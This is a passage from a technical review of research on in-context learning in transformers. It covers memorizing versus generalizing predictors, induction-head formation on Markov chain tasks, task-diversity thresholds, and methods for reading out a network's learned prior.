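The result is hard to explain if memorizing is slow because a list of tasks takes a long program to store. A list of 128 vectors and their negatives needs only half as many numbers as 256 unrelated vectors, yet the networks took longer to memorize it. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could still explain this if removing kurtosis reduced the benefit of memorizing. Turnbull and Simon report that the memorizing predictors for the three sets differ only slightly on new tasks, too little to explain the delays. Comparing how much each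 predictor improves on ridge regression on its own training tasks would test this possibility more directly.

The theory predicts the order of events in these transformers, but not their timing. The transformer trained on random draws began to memorize 256 tasks within 19 million prompts. The random-feature network described above needed about 10 million prompts to begin memorizing 8 tasks in half as many dimensions. Feature learning probably makes memorizing much faster, but the kernel theory cannot predict by how much.

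### Assumptions behind the theory

The calculations cover linear tasks with normally distributed inputs. Turnbull and Simon expect that in other problems, too, generalizing solutions are low-degree parts of memorizing ones, but they do not show this. For language, it isn't obvious what would replace the cumulants of a set of weight vectors.

Their method for finding eigenfunctions is also unproven in general. They sketch a possible proof and find good agreement in numerical checks on four kernels, using 25,600 samples. The learning-curve equations are approximations that worked well in their tests except when d = 1.

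### How learned features change the balance

*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares fixed and learned features on nonlinear tasks. A single-index task has a hidden direction a, and the label depends on the input x only through g = a·x/√d. In the paper's experiments, the label is about 0.87g + 0.35(g² − 1), plus a little noise. Only the direction a changes from task to task.

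Gu and colleagues' kernel learner computes a fixed list of linear and quadratic functions of each input, then applies linear attention to that list. For inputs with d = 32 coordinates, the list has D = 559 entries. Their feature learner applies linear attention to the original 32 coordinates and passes the result through a curve learned from data. They calculate the errors with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered materials, and simulations closely match the results.

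The attention matrix has D², or about 312,000, entries in the kernel learner, but only d² = 1,024 in the feature learner. The feature learner therefore needs far fewer prompts. For M = 24 and L = 1,024, the errors are:

| Training prompts N | Feature learner: training tasks | Feature learner: new tasks | Kernel learner: training tasks | Kernel learner: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36,864 | 0.061 | 0.421 | 0.088 | 0.675 |
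| 1,200,000 | 0.046 | 0.354 | 0.037 | 0.657 |
| unlimited (theory) | 0.035 | 0.357 | 0.023 | 0.671 |

With enough data, the kernel learner does better on the training tasks but remains much worse on new ones. The argument about spans from linear attention may explain this. A task now has 559 coordinates instead of 32, so 24 tasks span only a small part of the space.

The kernel learner's advantage on training tasks disappears as M grows. With unlimited training prompts, long contexts and M of at least d, its error on training tasks is about M/L, while the feature learner's is about 5d/(3L). The kernel learner therefore has lower error only when M is below 5d/3. For d = 24, this predicts a crossover at 40 tasks, and in simulations the crossover fell between 24 and 48.

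This crossover compares two learners instead of two stages of one learner, so it is different from M*. Learned features also reduce the number of examples needed in each prompt. Gu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited training data and tasks, the kernel learner needs a context length of order d² to recover the quadratic part of the label, while the feature learner needs only order d. But the feature learner's curve is tuned to the context length used in training, so its predictions can get worse on prompts of a very different length.

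Both learners use linear attention, so neither can become the memorizing predictor. Gu and colleagues leave softmax attention and deeper networks to later work, and their formulas do not show when a network that learns features would switch from generalizing to memorizing.

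## Markov chains and their two task thresholds

Gibson and colleagues study an ordinary two-layer transformer on Markov chain tasks and trace which of its parts produce each prediction. They find two critical task counts instead of one. With fewer than about 94 chains, the network never learns the full generalizing predictor. Between about 94 and 7,000 chains, it learns to generalize but later memorizes. With more than about 7,000, it apparently keeps generalizing indefinitely.

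These results rest on different kinds of evidence. The time the generalizing circuit takes to form is derived, but for a simplified network. The first threshold rests on a general argument, which two interventions support. The second threshold is an extrapolation from runs of finite length.

### Predicting the next state

A chain over ten states is a 10 × 10 table that gives the probability of moving from each state to each possible next state. Gibson and colleagues draw the M tables at random, with every possible set of probabilities equally likely. Each training sequence is L = 256 consecutive states from one chain, and the transformer predicts each state from those before it. Here N is the number of sequences seen so far, which reaches 128 million after a million training steps.

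Park, Lubana and colleagues introduced this problem in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), using sequences of 512 states and between 4 and 2,048 chains. They also identified the four predictors that Gibson and colleagues use to describe the network.

The four predictors arise because a prompt can provide two kinds of evidence. A predictor can count pairs of neighbouring states (bigrams), or it can ignore the order and count single states (unigrams). Suppose the prompt ends in state s. The pair generalizing predictor applies the add-one rule to what followed s earlier in the prompt:

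probability of t = (moves from s to t + 1) / (moves out of s + 10)

This is the Bayes-optimal predictor for new chains. The single-state generalizing predictor applies the add-one rule to all the states in the prompt, as in the topic model, and ignores s.

The two memorizing predictors weight the stored chains differently. The pair version bases each chain's weight on that chain's probabilities for all the observed moves, which is optimal for the training chains. The single-state version uses only how often the chain visits each state in the long run.

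A case with two states, A and B, shows the difference. The prompt is ABABABABA, and the stored chains are one that switches state with probability 0.9 and one that switches with probability 0.5. For two states, the add-one rule adds 2 to the denominator instead of 10. The four predictors give these probabilities that B comes next:

| | Single states | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizing | 5/11 = 0.45 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
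| Memorizing | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Both stored chains spend half their time in each state, so single-state counts don't distinguish them, and the memorizing predictor that uses these counts averages the chains' switching probabilities, 0.9 and 0.5. The eight observed switches are 110 times as probable under the first chain, so the memorizing predictor that uses pair counts gives the second chain almost no weight.

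With ten states and M = 128, the pair-memorizing predictor comes close to its lowest loss after about 100 states of the prompt, and the single-state memorizing predictor after about 1,000. The pair-generalizing predictor needs about 10,000 to do nearly as well as the pair-memorizing one, because it must estimate 90 free probabilities from the prompt.

### Four phases of training

Park and colleagues found that a two-layer transformer behaves like one of these four predictors over most combinations of M and training time. They call the region where it matches a given predictor an algorithmic phase, and they mapped the phases with two tests. To detect the use of pairs, they shuffled the prompt, which destroys the information in pairs but leaves the single-state counts unchanged. A large change in the predictions shows that the network uses pairs. To detect memorizing, they gave the network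 a prompt from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equally large set of fresh ones.

Park and colleagues also fitted the network's output as a weighted average of all four predictors, using only prompts from training chains. These weights predicted how the network's error on new chains rose and fell during training. In a run with 64 chains, the network first followed the single-state generalizing predictor and then the pair generalizing one. After about 1,000 steps, it began to shift slowly to the pair memorizing predictor. They could reconstruct the stored transition tables from the network's feed-forward neurons after this shift, but not while the network was generalizing.

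Gibson and colleagues reproduced the four phases and described the path through them:

| Chains M | Order of predictors during training |
|---|---|
| below about 94 | single-state generalizing, single-state memorizing, then gradually pair memorizing |
| about 94 to 7,000 | single-state generalizing, abruptly pair generalizing, later pair memorizing |
| above about 7,000 | single-state generalizing, abruptly pair generalizing |

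The upper end of this map depends on the extrapolation. The phases persisted across many changes to the network and data, except in a one-layer transformer, which never reached either pair phase.

### The induction head

To find the circuit behind each phase, Gibson and colleagues treated the transformer as a network of connections between its attention layers, feed-forward blocks and output. They replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average over many sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They then kept only the important connections, which left a small circuit for each phase.

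The pair generalizing circuit is an induction head, two attention layers that together look up which states followed earlier occurrences of the current state. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it and stores a copy of that position's state alongside its own. In the second layer, the final position compares its state with those stored copies, attends to the positions where they match, and averages the states at those positions.

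If a prompt contains A followed by B, later A followed by C, and ends in A, the head therefore outputs half B and half C. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) gives the general formula. When the prompt ends in s, the output for t is the number of moves from s to t divided by the number of moves out of s. This is the pair generalizing predictor without the 1 added to each count. A feed-forward block after the head can convert these frequencies into the log probabilities the output layer needs.

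Language models of any size also form induction heads very early in pretraining if they have several heads and at least two layers. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), it is unclear when and why natural text produces them.

### A circuit that recognizes stored chains

The pair memorizing circuit also begins by looking at the previous state, but its second attention layer does not search for matches. It works in three steps:

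1. The first feed-forward block encodes each pair of neighbouring states as a vector.
2. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole prompt.
3. The second feed-forward block combines the average with the current state and outputs the transition probabilities of the recognized chain.

Gibson and colleagues call this an encoder-pool-decoder circuit and the average a task vector, since it tells the decoder which chain produced the prompt.

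The encoding has to be nonlinear. If the vector for a pair were the sum of one vector for each state, the average would depend only on how often each state occurred. The alternating prompt ABABABABA would have almost the same average as AAAAABBBB, and the decoder could not distinguish a chain that switches often from one that rarely switches.

To test this account, they took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network was reading a sequence from another. The network then applied the first chain's transition probabilities to the current state of the second sequence to make its prediction. Other tests showed that the task vector mainly encodes which stored chain is likely, rather than a compressed table of pair counts.

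At larger M (64 or 128 chains), the small circuit alone did not reproduce the network's predictions well, and adding single connections helped only slightly. Swapping task vectors still worked in both cases, so the network still seems to perform the averaging step even where it uses additional connections.

### How the induction head gets started

The two layers of an induction head are of little use separately, because one stores copies of previous states and the other uses those copies for matching. It is therefore hard to see how gradient descent starts to learn either layer. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) describes the typical result on Markov chains, in which the loss falls quickly at first, plateaus for a long time, and then drops suddenly as the head forms.

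Gibson and colleagues explain the plateau with a reduced, attention-only model. They let M go to infinity, so memorizing is impossible, and give every state its own coordinate. The ten states are statistically interchangeable, so each large weight matrix reduces to a single number. This leaves eight parameters, plus a set of weights for attending to particular distances back in the prompt.

The reduced model's prediction is a weighted average of four simple predictions. One repeats the last state, and gradient descent quickly removes it because it predicts badly. The other three are identical at first, because attention is spread evenly over the prompt and each returns the state frequencies. The model therefore begins as the single-state generalizing predictor, with a weight of one third on each of the three.

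In simulations, only two attention parameters then grow. The number δ sets how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and β sets how strongly the second layer attends to matches. A rough calculation suggests that the loss near the starting point changes only with the product βδ. The start would then be a saddle point where the gradient is zero, with nothing to favour two positive values over two negative ones. A more careful calculation gives

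loss ≈ plateau loss − c_β β − c_δ δ

with two small positive coefficients:

c_δ ≈ F/(3L) and c_β ≈ I × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/L)/(3L)

The coefficient c_δ exists because a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier. The state before the last one is therefore a slightly better guess for the next state than a random state from the prompt. The probabilities of returning after two steps, summed over the ten starting states, come to 1.08 on average, compared with 1 for a chain with no memory. The excess is F = 9/110. This push is unrelated to matching, and most of it comes from a part of the model that the finished induction head does not use.

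The other coefficient, c_β, comes from running averages. While the first layer still attends evenly, each position i stores the average of all states up to i. If the state at position i is one that often follows s, the state just before it is more likely than usual to be s, so the stored average contains slightly more s than usual, by an amount of order 1/i. When the prompt ends in s, attending a little more to earlier positions with this excess therefore favours the states that tend to follow s.

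These small excesses add up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/L, which is roughly log L + 0.58. The constant I depends only on the distribution of the chains, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is positive for any chain whose next state depends on its current one. Gibson and colleagues leave out another term, which they could not prove to be positive but found numerically to be negligible.

Gradient descent now increases β at a constant rate c_β. Once β is of order one, the exponentials in the attention formula take over and the loss falls steeply. The formation time is therefore about 1/c_β, which gives

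formation time ∝ L / log L

When the network predicts only the state after a full-length prompt, increasing L from 256 to 1,024 multiplies the time by about 3.3, calculated with the exact sum. Training on every position gives 2L/(log L)² instead, because short prompts provide a stronger training signal.

### How far the formation law reaches

To test the derivation directly, Gibson and colleagues replaced the second-to-last state of each sequence with a newly drawn one. This destroys the two-step return effect and should set c_δ to zero, so that δ can grow only through its coupling to β. Since β grows in proportion to training time t, δ should then grow as t². Both predictions held in the reduced model, whereas with unaltered data δ grew in proportion to t.

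The L/log L law also matched a two-layer transformer without its first feed-forward block. It still held in a network with learned embeddings and attention matrices, trained by plain gradient descent, when each distance between positions had its own learned weight. It failed with rotary position encoding, which represents distance by rotating the vectors that attention compares. With AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each gradient by its recent size, training on every position made the formation time roughly independent of L. The rescaling can cancel the small factor that slows formation on long prompts.

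The transformer that showed the four phases, and whose thresholds were measured, uses both AdamW and rotary encoding, so the derived law for when an induction head forms does not carry over to it. The derivation still explains why an induction head can form at all and why it appears suddenly.

The dependence on L also varies between problems. In the one-layer theory of Nguyen and Reddy, the time to learn copying is proportional to L. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, find that this time grows as L² for a two-layer attention network on item-label pairs. They prove that if all weights start at zero, training changes the weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the network is. Three of the 19 account for the induction head, and the L² law assumes that only those three can change.

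Doubling the prompt length therefore quadruples the formation time in their problem but less than doubles it for Markov chains. The items and labels in their problem are independent of one another, so the data lack the correlations between neighbouring states that raise β and δ. That may explain part of the difference, although the two theories also use different loss functions.

### The first threshold and the speed of each circuit

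To measure the first threshold, Gibson and colleagues recorded the share of the second layer's attention that went to matching positions. They counted a run as generalizing if this share passed 0.45 within 10,000 steps, then searched over M and found the threshold at about 94 chains. Park and colleagues, using longer sequences, had seen error on new chains drop abruptly at about 64 chains.

Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks, each with a different random seed, on 94 chains, a number near the threshold. Some formed an induction head early, and the rest had not formed one after 50,000 steps. Earlier experiments on classification found the same split between seeds.

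Their explanation, like that of Chan and colleagues, uses a gate to mix two predictions, here from circuits a and b:

prediction = g × prediction of a + (1 − g) × prediction of b

When circuit a gives the correct next state a higher probability than circuit b does, gradient descent raises the gate g. The gradient has a factor of g for circuit a and 1 − g for circuit b, so at g = 0.9 circuit b's factor is a ninth of circuit a's.

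If the gate adjusts faster than the circuits, the circuit that improves first will extend its lead and dominate, even if the other would eventually have predicted better. The induction head takes about the same time to form at any M above the threshold, while memorizing takes longer with more chains, so beyond some M the induction head improves first. An abrupt change in one circuit makes the switch abrupt too.

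This argument is qualitative, and Gibson and colleagues do not derive from it the number 94 or any formula for how the threshold depends on L or network size. The gate cannot shut off the losing circuit completely, since networks trained on somewhat more than 94 chains do memorize later.

A simpler explanation would be that the better predictor wins. On training chains, the single-state memorizing predictor has a lower loss than the pair generalizing predictor when M is small and a higher loss when M is large. The losses cross without any difference in speed. To separate the two explanations, Gibson and colleagues changed the speed of each circuit:

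| Intervention | Change in the first threshold |
|---|---|
| Slow the induction head | about 2 times higher |
| Speed up memorizing | about 10 times higher |

To slow the learning of the induction head, they reduced the gradient through the first layer's attention to the previous state to a tenth of its normal size, and trained for ten times as many steps to compensate. The network still computed the same predictions from any given weights, so the possible solutions and their losses did not change. The higher threshold is therefore good evidence that the speed of learning matters. It also counts against a pure capacity explanation, because the network could store as many chains as before.

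Making the gradient ten times smaller only doubled the threshold. This is unsurprising because the intervention acts on one of the two attention steps in an induction head, and in the reduced model the other step mostly determines how long the head takes to form.

To speed up memorizing, they gave the second feed-forward block a learned vector that identified the chain behind each sequence. The single-state memorizing circuit then formed faster at small M, while the induction head still formed at its usual time at large M. This intervention had a larger effect but is harder to interpret, because the network no longer has to infer the chain from the prompt, which makes memorizing more accurate as well as faster, especially early in a sequence.

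Park and colleagues found that widening the network, so that it represents each state with 256 numbers instead of 64, raised the number of chains needed for the pair generalizing phase 16-fold, to 1,024. They infer that memorizing appears relatively sooner in a wider network, since nothing suggests that it cannot form an induction head. But width also increases capacity, so this result does not isolate speed as the first intervention does.

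The number of states in each chain also matters. With two states instead of ten, the pair generalizing phase almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. A two-state chain has only two free probabilities, compared with 90 for a ten-state chain, and Park and colleagues conclude that the network can easily store the transition tables of that many two-state chains.

### The second threshold and the delay before memorizing

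Between the two thresholds, generalization is transient. Gibson and colleagues measured the delay from the formation of the head until the training loss fell below that of the pair generalizing predictor, which is impossible without some memorizing. The delay followed

delay ∝ 1 / (M₂ − M)^γ, with γ ≈ 2 and M₂ ≈ 7,000

Here M₂ is the second threshold, where the delay becomes infinite. Compared with the delay at 1,000 chains, the formula gives a delay 4 times as long at 4,000 chains, 36 times as long at 6,000 and 3,600 times as long at 6,900.

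Most of the growth is therefore close to the threshold, where the necessary runs are longest. A very steep but finite curve might fit equally well over the range that researchers can practically test. Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that the training loss keeps falling slowly at high M, and that a network that seems to generalize permanently might still memorize after much longer training.

Another estimate of M₂ comes from counting the chains a network has memorized. A chain counts as memorized if the network's loss on it is at least 0.001 nats lower than the pair generalizing predictor's. This margin is about the size of the random differences seen in networks trained on an unlimited supply of chains. Above roughly 256 chains, networks memorized only some of them, and the final share declined as M grew. Extending this decline in a straight line to zero gives an estimate for M₂ of about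 5,000 chains.

The two estimates are reasonably close, but both are extrapolations from the same kind of network. The choice of a straight line is also debatable. If a network's only limit were room for 200 chains, it could still store 200 out of 10,000, and the share would shrink without reaching zero. For the share to reach zero, having many chains must also make it harder to store or recognize any of them.

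A finite M₂ would be an exception to the claim that a network inevitably memorizes its pretraining tasks given enough data. The induction head may be the best solution a network can achieve if it cannot represent thousands of chains accurately.

### Where the capacity limit lies

To see what might limit memorizing, Gibson and colleagues built a minimal version of the encoder-pool-decoder circuit. An encoder receives each pair of neighbouring states directly, the model averages the encoder's output vectors, and a decoder reads the average together with the current state. The model has no way to match states, so it cannot form an induction head. As M grows, the model eventually stops beating the pair generalizing predictor on training chains, and they treat the M where this happens as the equivalent of M₂.

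Adding a second hidden layer to the decoder raised the threshold from around 100 chains to between 1,000 and 10,000, while adding one to the encoder barely changed it. The encoder's job, recognizing a pair of states, is easy, but the decoder has to store the transition tables of all the chains and retrieve the right row. The threshold also grew roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, for vectors of up to about 100 numbers.

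These results support a capacity limit but do not explain the figure of 7,000. The transformer's second feed-forward block has one hidden layer, and the minimal model with one hidden layer has a threshold nearer 100. Other connections in the transformer could help with storage, but Gibson and colleagues do not work out how much they add. They also measured the minimal model's threshold in runs of 400,000 steps, so slow learning could account for part of the limit.

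In the minimal model, this circuit can also generalize. A table of pair frequencies for ten states has 100 entries, so a task vector of about 100 numbers can carry the whole table to the decoder. With a vector that large and enough chains, the model approached the loss of the pair generalizing predictor on new chains. The full transformer behaved similarly when Gibson and colleagues ruled out an induction head by forcing the second attention layer to average evenly. All four phases appeared once the network represented each state with more than about 100 numbers. Their standard transformer uses 64, which is too few to hold the full table, and it generalizes with an induction head instead.

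## Experiments that vary data per task, model size and the spread of tasks

Most experiments on task diversity increase the number of tasks M while keeping the number of training sequences N fixed, so each task appears in fewer sequences, about N/M. In a standard run by Raventós and colleagues, a network with 2^20 tasks is trained on about 120 prompts per task, roughly a thousandth of the number it would get with 2^10 tasks. If the network generalizes at high M, the cause could be the number of tasks or the shortage of data on each.

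The explanations in the earlier sections disagree about what decides whether a network memorizes its pretraining tasks. If data per parameter decides it, as in Cagnetta and Christensen's topic model, a network with enough data on each task should memorize any number of them. If capacity decides it, the network should fail beyond some number of tasks M, however much data it gets. If learning speed decides it, the outcome should depend on how often each task comes up while the generalizing circuit is forming. The shape of the task set could also matter even with data per task and model size fixed, as it did when Turnbull and Simon removed the kurtosis from a set of 256 tasks.

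The regression experiments partly separate these causes. Each task appears in about 15,600 prompts both with 2^13 tasks and batches of 256 prompts and with 2^15 tasks and batches of 1,024. Yet extra data moved the networks towards the memorizing predictor at 2^13 tasks and towards ridge regression at 2^15. Data per task therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least over the fourfold range of data that Raventós and colleagues tried.

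### Rare chains with a fixed share of the data

Yan and colleagues tested the confound directly by training transformers on Markov chains with six states. Three common chains supplied 90% of the training sequences, and a set of rare chains shared the other 10% equally, so doubling the number of rare chains halved the data on each. The standard network had six layers and represented each state with 128 numbers, and these runs lasted 30,000 steps.

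To place a network between the two optimal predictors, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its predictions from each and took

score = log(divergence from the memorizing predictor / divergence from the generalizing predictor)

A negative score means the network is closer to the memorizing predictor. The number of rare chains at which the score crosses zero corresponds to M*.

They then repeated the experiment with one change. Each rare chain always made up about 0.16% of the data, its share when there were 64 of them, so the rare chains together took up more of the data as their number grew. The total amount of data and the number of steps stayed the same.

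| Rare chains | Share of each, shrinking | Score | Share of each, fixed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5% | −4.15 | 0.16% | −1.28 |
| 16 | 0.63% | −2.99 | 0.16% | −1.63 |
| 64 | 0.16% | −1.45 | 0.16% | −1.45 |
| 256 | 0.04% | +0.90 | 0.16% | −0.56 |
| 1,024 | 0.01% | +2.99 | not possible | – |

The network switched to generalizing at around 150 rare chains when shares shrank, but kept retrieving stored chains at every count tested when shares were fixed. The row for 256 chains is the most informative because the same network, with the same number of tasks, either generalized or retrieved stored chains depending on how much data each rare chain received.

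Yan and colleagues conclude that the shrinking data per task drives the switch, not the task count itself. Their results don't fully support this. The fixed-share sweep has to stop at 640 rare chains, because they would then make up all of the training data. The score was already rising towards zero at 256 chains, and a straight line through the last two points would cross zero at about 620, just inside that limit.

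They also trained a network on 1,024 rare chains that together made up 80% of the data, so each had half the fixed share. It generalized, scoring +1.75. In the original sweep, each of 128 chains would have had the same share, and interpolating between the neighbouring scores gives about −0.3 for that network. So with equal data per chain, the network with eight times as many chains was much closer to the generalizing predictor. This comparison isn't clean either, because the common chains supplied 90% of the data in the original sweep and 20% in the new run, which changes how much the network gains by learning to predict unfamiliar chains.

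The experiment is good evidence that data per task matters, as Cagnetta and Christensen's theory requires. It doesn't rule out an effect of learning speed, because fixing each chain's share of the data also fixes how often that chain appears per training step. Gibson and colleagues had to slow down one circuit to show that speed alone can move a threshold. Yan and colleagues report that longer training moved the switch to higher task counts, which hints that speed isn't the only cause here, since the result fits a gradual accumulation of data better than a competition in learning speed that is decided early in training.

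### Wider networks

Going back to shrinking shares, Yan and colleagues varied the width of the network, meaning the number of values that represent each state:

| Width | Rare chains at the switch |
|---|---|
| 32 | 2^5.0, or 32 |
| 64 | 2^6.4, or about 84 |
| 128 | 2^7.2, or about 150 |
| 256 | 2^8.3, or about 320 |
| 512 | 2^8.6, or about 390 |

They tested only task counts that are powers of four (4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024), so these positions are interpolations. The switch occurred at every width they tested. A network 16 times as wide memorized about 12 times as many rare chains before switching, but the last doubling of the width increased that number by only about a quarter.

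A capacity limit would produce this pattern if something else, such as data per task, became the main constraint in the widest networks. The regression results are consistent with this. Raventós and colleagues found that increasing width raised the threshold for their small network but not for their larger one, and Carroll and colleagues found only slightly lower thresholds in smaller architectures. Park and colleagues found a much larger effect on ten-state chains, where increasing width from 64 to 256 raised the threshold 16-fold, compared with less than fourfold here.

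Changing a network's width does not test capacity alone, though. A wider network has more room to store chains, but it may also learn them faster, and in the fits by Wurgaft and colleagues it had a weaker preference for simple predictors. All three differences would move the switch in the same direction.

### Stored and new tasks in separate directions

The same networks also show that a model can both memorize and generalize. Yan and colleagues averaged a network's internal state over many long sequences from each common chain, then subtracted the overall average to get one "task vector" per chain. Three such vectors form the corners of a triangle. As the network reads a sequence from a common chain, its state moves towards that chain's corner, and the state's position in the triangle closely follows the Bayesian probabilities of the three chains.

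A two-dimensional plane is too small to describe new chains, because the next-state probabilities in a six-state chain have five degrees of freedom. A network that predicts new chains well must therefore also use directions outside the plane. When training included many rare chains, those directions were almost perpendicular to the plane.

To check that the network uses both the plane and the other directions, they removed each in turn and measured the damage as a percentage of what the network normally gains from reading the prompt. When they removed the plane, the damage was 132% on common chains and 13% on new ones. When they removed the other directions, it was 2% on common chains and almost 100% on new ones.

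A single network can thus retrieve its common tasks and still infer new ones from the prompt. A formula with one overall weight between two predictors, like that of Wurgaft and colleagues, cannot describe this. Accounts in which each task is memorized once there is enough data on it, such as Chan and colleagues' gate, fit better. But the training data here deliberately made some tasks more common than others, and a network trained on equally common tasks might not split so clearly between retrieval and inference.

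### Tasks confined to part of the sphere

The number of tasks doesn't measure how different they are from one another. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied the spread of tasks separately from their number. Their regression tasks are weight vectors of length one in d = 10 dimensions, all within an angle φ of a fixed central direction. At φ = 15° the tasks are nearly alike, at 90° they cover half of the unit sphere, and at 180° they cover all of it.

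The first experiments drew a new task for every training prompt, with no limit on the number of tasks. The transformers had ten layers and received prompts of 50 inputs with noiseless labels. Networks trained with φ below about 120° predicted well for new tasks inside the training region but badly outside it. Above about 120°, they predicted about equally well everywhere on the sphere. With label noise of variance 0.25, this change occurred at about 135°.

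The Bayes-optimal predictor for the training region assigns zero probability to tasks outside that region. A task 175° from the centre is 55° from the nearest task in a 120° region, so even with a long prompt the optimal predictor can do no better than pick a task near the edge. Its squared error would be about 0.85, compared with 1 for always answering zero. The transformers did far better, so they were not even following the optimal predictor for the continuous distribution of their training tasks. Above 120° they behaved much like ordinary least squares.

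The fraction of the sphere covered doesn't explain the threshold, because Goddard and colleagues found the change at about the same angle in three dimensions as in ten. A region with φ = 120° covers only 75% of the sphere in three dimensions. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so the same angle covers 94%, and φ = 135° covers more than 99%.

### A phase diagram for number and spread

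Goddard and colleagues then varied both quantities at once. They trained 480 networks, four for each combination of 12 angles and 10 task counts from 4 to 2,048. They called a loss low if it was below 1% of the largest possible loss, which for tasks inside the training region depends on the size of the region. Without that adjustment, narrow regions would look easy, since any guess inside one is close to the right answer. The results fall into three phases:

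| Training tasks | New tasks inside the region | Tasks outside the region |
|---|---|---|
| too few | high loss | high loss |
| many, but close together | low loss | high loss |
| many and widely spread | low loss | low loss |

The boundary for tasks outside the training region runs diagonally across the diagram, so the spread a network needs depends on the number of training tasks, M. But when the region was narrow (small φ), networks failed outside it even with an unlimited supply of tasks. M therefore predicts whether a network will handle new tasks of the kind it was trained on, but it is a poor predictor for tasks of a different kind.

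Every network received 58,000 batches of 128 prompts, or 7.4 million prompts in total. That is 1.9 million prompts per task for 4 tasks and about 3,600 for 2,048, so the boundary between too few tasks and enough has the usual confound that data per task falls as the number of tasks rises. Varying the angle φ at a fixed number of tasks M alters neither the data per task nor the number of tasks to store, so the change near 120° is evidence that the shape of the task set matters. Capacity also looks unimportant for this change, since it occurred at the same angle in networks with two, three and ten layers, although these tests did not vary the width.

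Learning speed is harder to rule out. With φ = 45°, the network at first used only the part of each input along the central direction, and began using the other directions later. This suggests that spread affects the order in which a network learns, even though all the networks had stopped improving by the end of training.

The change doesn't always come at 120°. It came at 135° in a classification version, and at 60° or 135° in a small nonlinear problem, depending on whether the experimenters drew all the parameters from one sphere or from a separate sphere for each layer.

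### Why the span of the tasks is not enough

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) develop a theory of task spread for linear attention in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*. Their training tasks come from several subspaces, such as two different planes in a larger space. They prove that with long prompts the trained layer handles any task in the combined span of these subspaces, including combinations that never occur in training. If a test subspace is tilted out of the span by an angle θ, the layer loses a fraction sin²θ of the signal, which is a quarter at 30°. A GPT-2-style transformer showed the same pattern.

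This extends Letey and colleagues' result that linear attention needs only enough tasks to span the directions in which tasks vary. The theory does not explain the 120° threshold. Even a narrow region of the sphere contains vectors that span all ten dimensions, so the theory predicts success at any φ above zero if prompts are long enough.

The theory still fails for prompts of ordinary length. The simplified layer described earlier predicts xᵀΓu, where Γ depends on the tasks only through S, the average of wwᵀ. Replacing w by −w leaves wwᵀ unchanged, so half a sphere has the same S as the whole sphere. The layer would therefore learn the same weights from both and generalize everywhere at φ = 90°, where the transformers still failed. Their failure must involve a property of the tasks that changes sign with w, such as the mean. Turnbull and Simon's cumulant expansion includes such properties,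 but nobody has used it to derive an angle.

Kwon and colleagues also give a reason why the effects of task spread and learning speed are hard to separate. When two training subspaces overlap, the shared directions have twice the variance of the others. Linear attention learns the shared directions first, then quickly learns the rest. Training on the overlapping mixture is faster than training on tasks spread evenly over the same span, so changing the shape of the task set can affect results by changing how fast the model learns.

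### Reading out a network's prior

All of these experiments compare a network's predictions with those of a reference predictor, but different priors can give the same prediction. In the example with stored tasks w = +1 and w = −1, the memorizing predictor has a prior with two points and ridge regression has a bell curve, yet both estimate w as zero before seeing any data.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, recover the whole prior with predictive Monte Carlo. They generate a long sequence from the network's own predictions, estimate the task from that sequence, and repeat this many times.

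Coin flips show why this works. A predictor with a uniform prior over a coin's bias follows the add-one rule, so it gives heads a probability of 1/2 at first and 2/3 after one head. If it generates flips from its own predictions, early flips influence all later ones, and the share of heads settles at a different value in each run. Over many runs, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1, matching the uniform prior. If the predictor had instead memorized two coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, the share of heads would settle at one of those two values in every run. Starting the runs from a prompt instead of an empty sequence gives the posterior, which is the probability of each task after seeing the prompt.

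For regression, the experimenters supply random inputs, the network generates the labels, and a least-squares fit to the completed sequence gives a weight vector. Because the network has to produce a full probability distribution for each label, Aswadi and colleagues replaced the usual single-number output with probabilities for 256 intervals. They trained two-layer transformers with d = 8 on 1 to 65,536 tasks.

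With 8 tasks, the recovered prior was concentrated near the training tasks, and the posterior on prompts from those tasks matched the memorizing predictor's. As the number of tasks M grew, the posterior moved towards the generalizing predictor's on both familiar and new tasks. With 32 tasks, the posterior first approached the generalizing one during training and later turned towards the memorizing one. Urns and Markov chains gave similar results. For urns, the method also revealed a switch that did not show up in the network's predictions on the same prompts of 16 draws.

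The prior is less useful at high M, because a larger set of random tasks more closely resembles the distribution it came from. Aswadi and colleagues don't say how many tasks make the two priors indistinguishable, but we can estimate this from their measure, the energy distance, which compares the typical gap between samples from two distributions with the gaps within each. For standard normal tasks in eight dimensions, the expected energy distance between the M-task prior and the continuous one is about 3.9/M. The random error from R generated sequences shrinks roughly as 1/R, and they used 3,000 sequences, so the two priors should be hard to tell apart once M reaches the thousands. The posterior stays informative up to larger M, because a prompt leaves only a few stored tasks plausible, while the continuous posterior is still spread smoothly over a range of tasks.

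The method assumes that the probability of a generated sequence does not depend on the order of its examples, or at least that this becomes true in the long run. A trained network satisfies this assumption only approximately, and Aswadi and colleagues did not verify it. When the result matches a known prior or posterior, the match supports the result. But with 8 regression tasks and a prompt from a new task, the posterior matched neither reference, and they cannot tell whether the network differs from both or the method fails in that case. They also trained only one network per setting.

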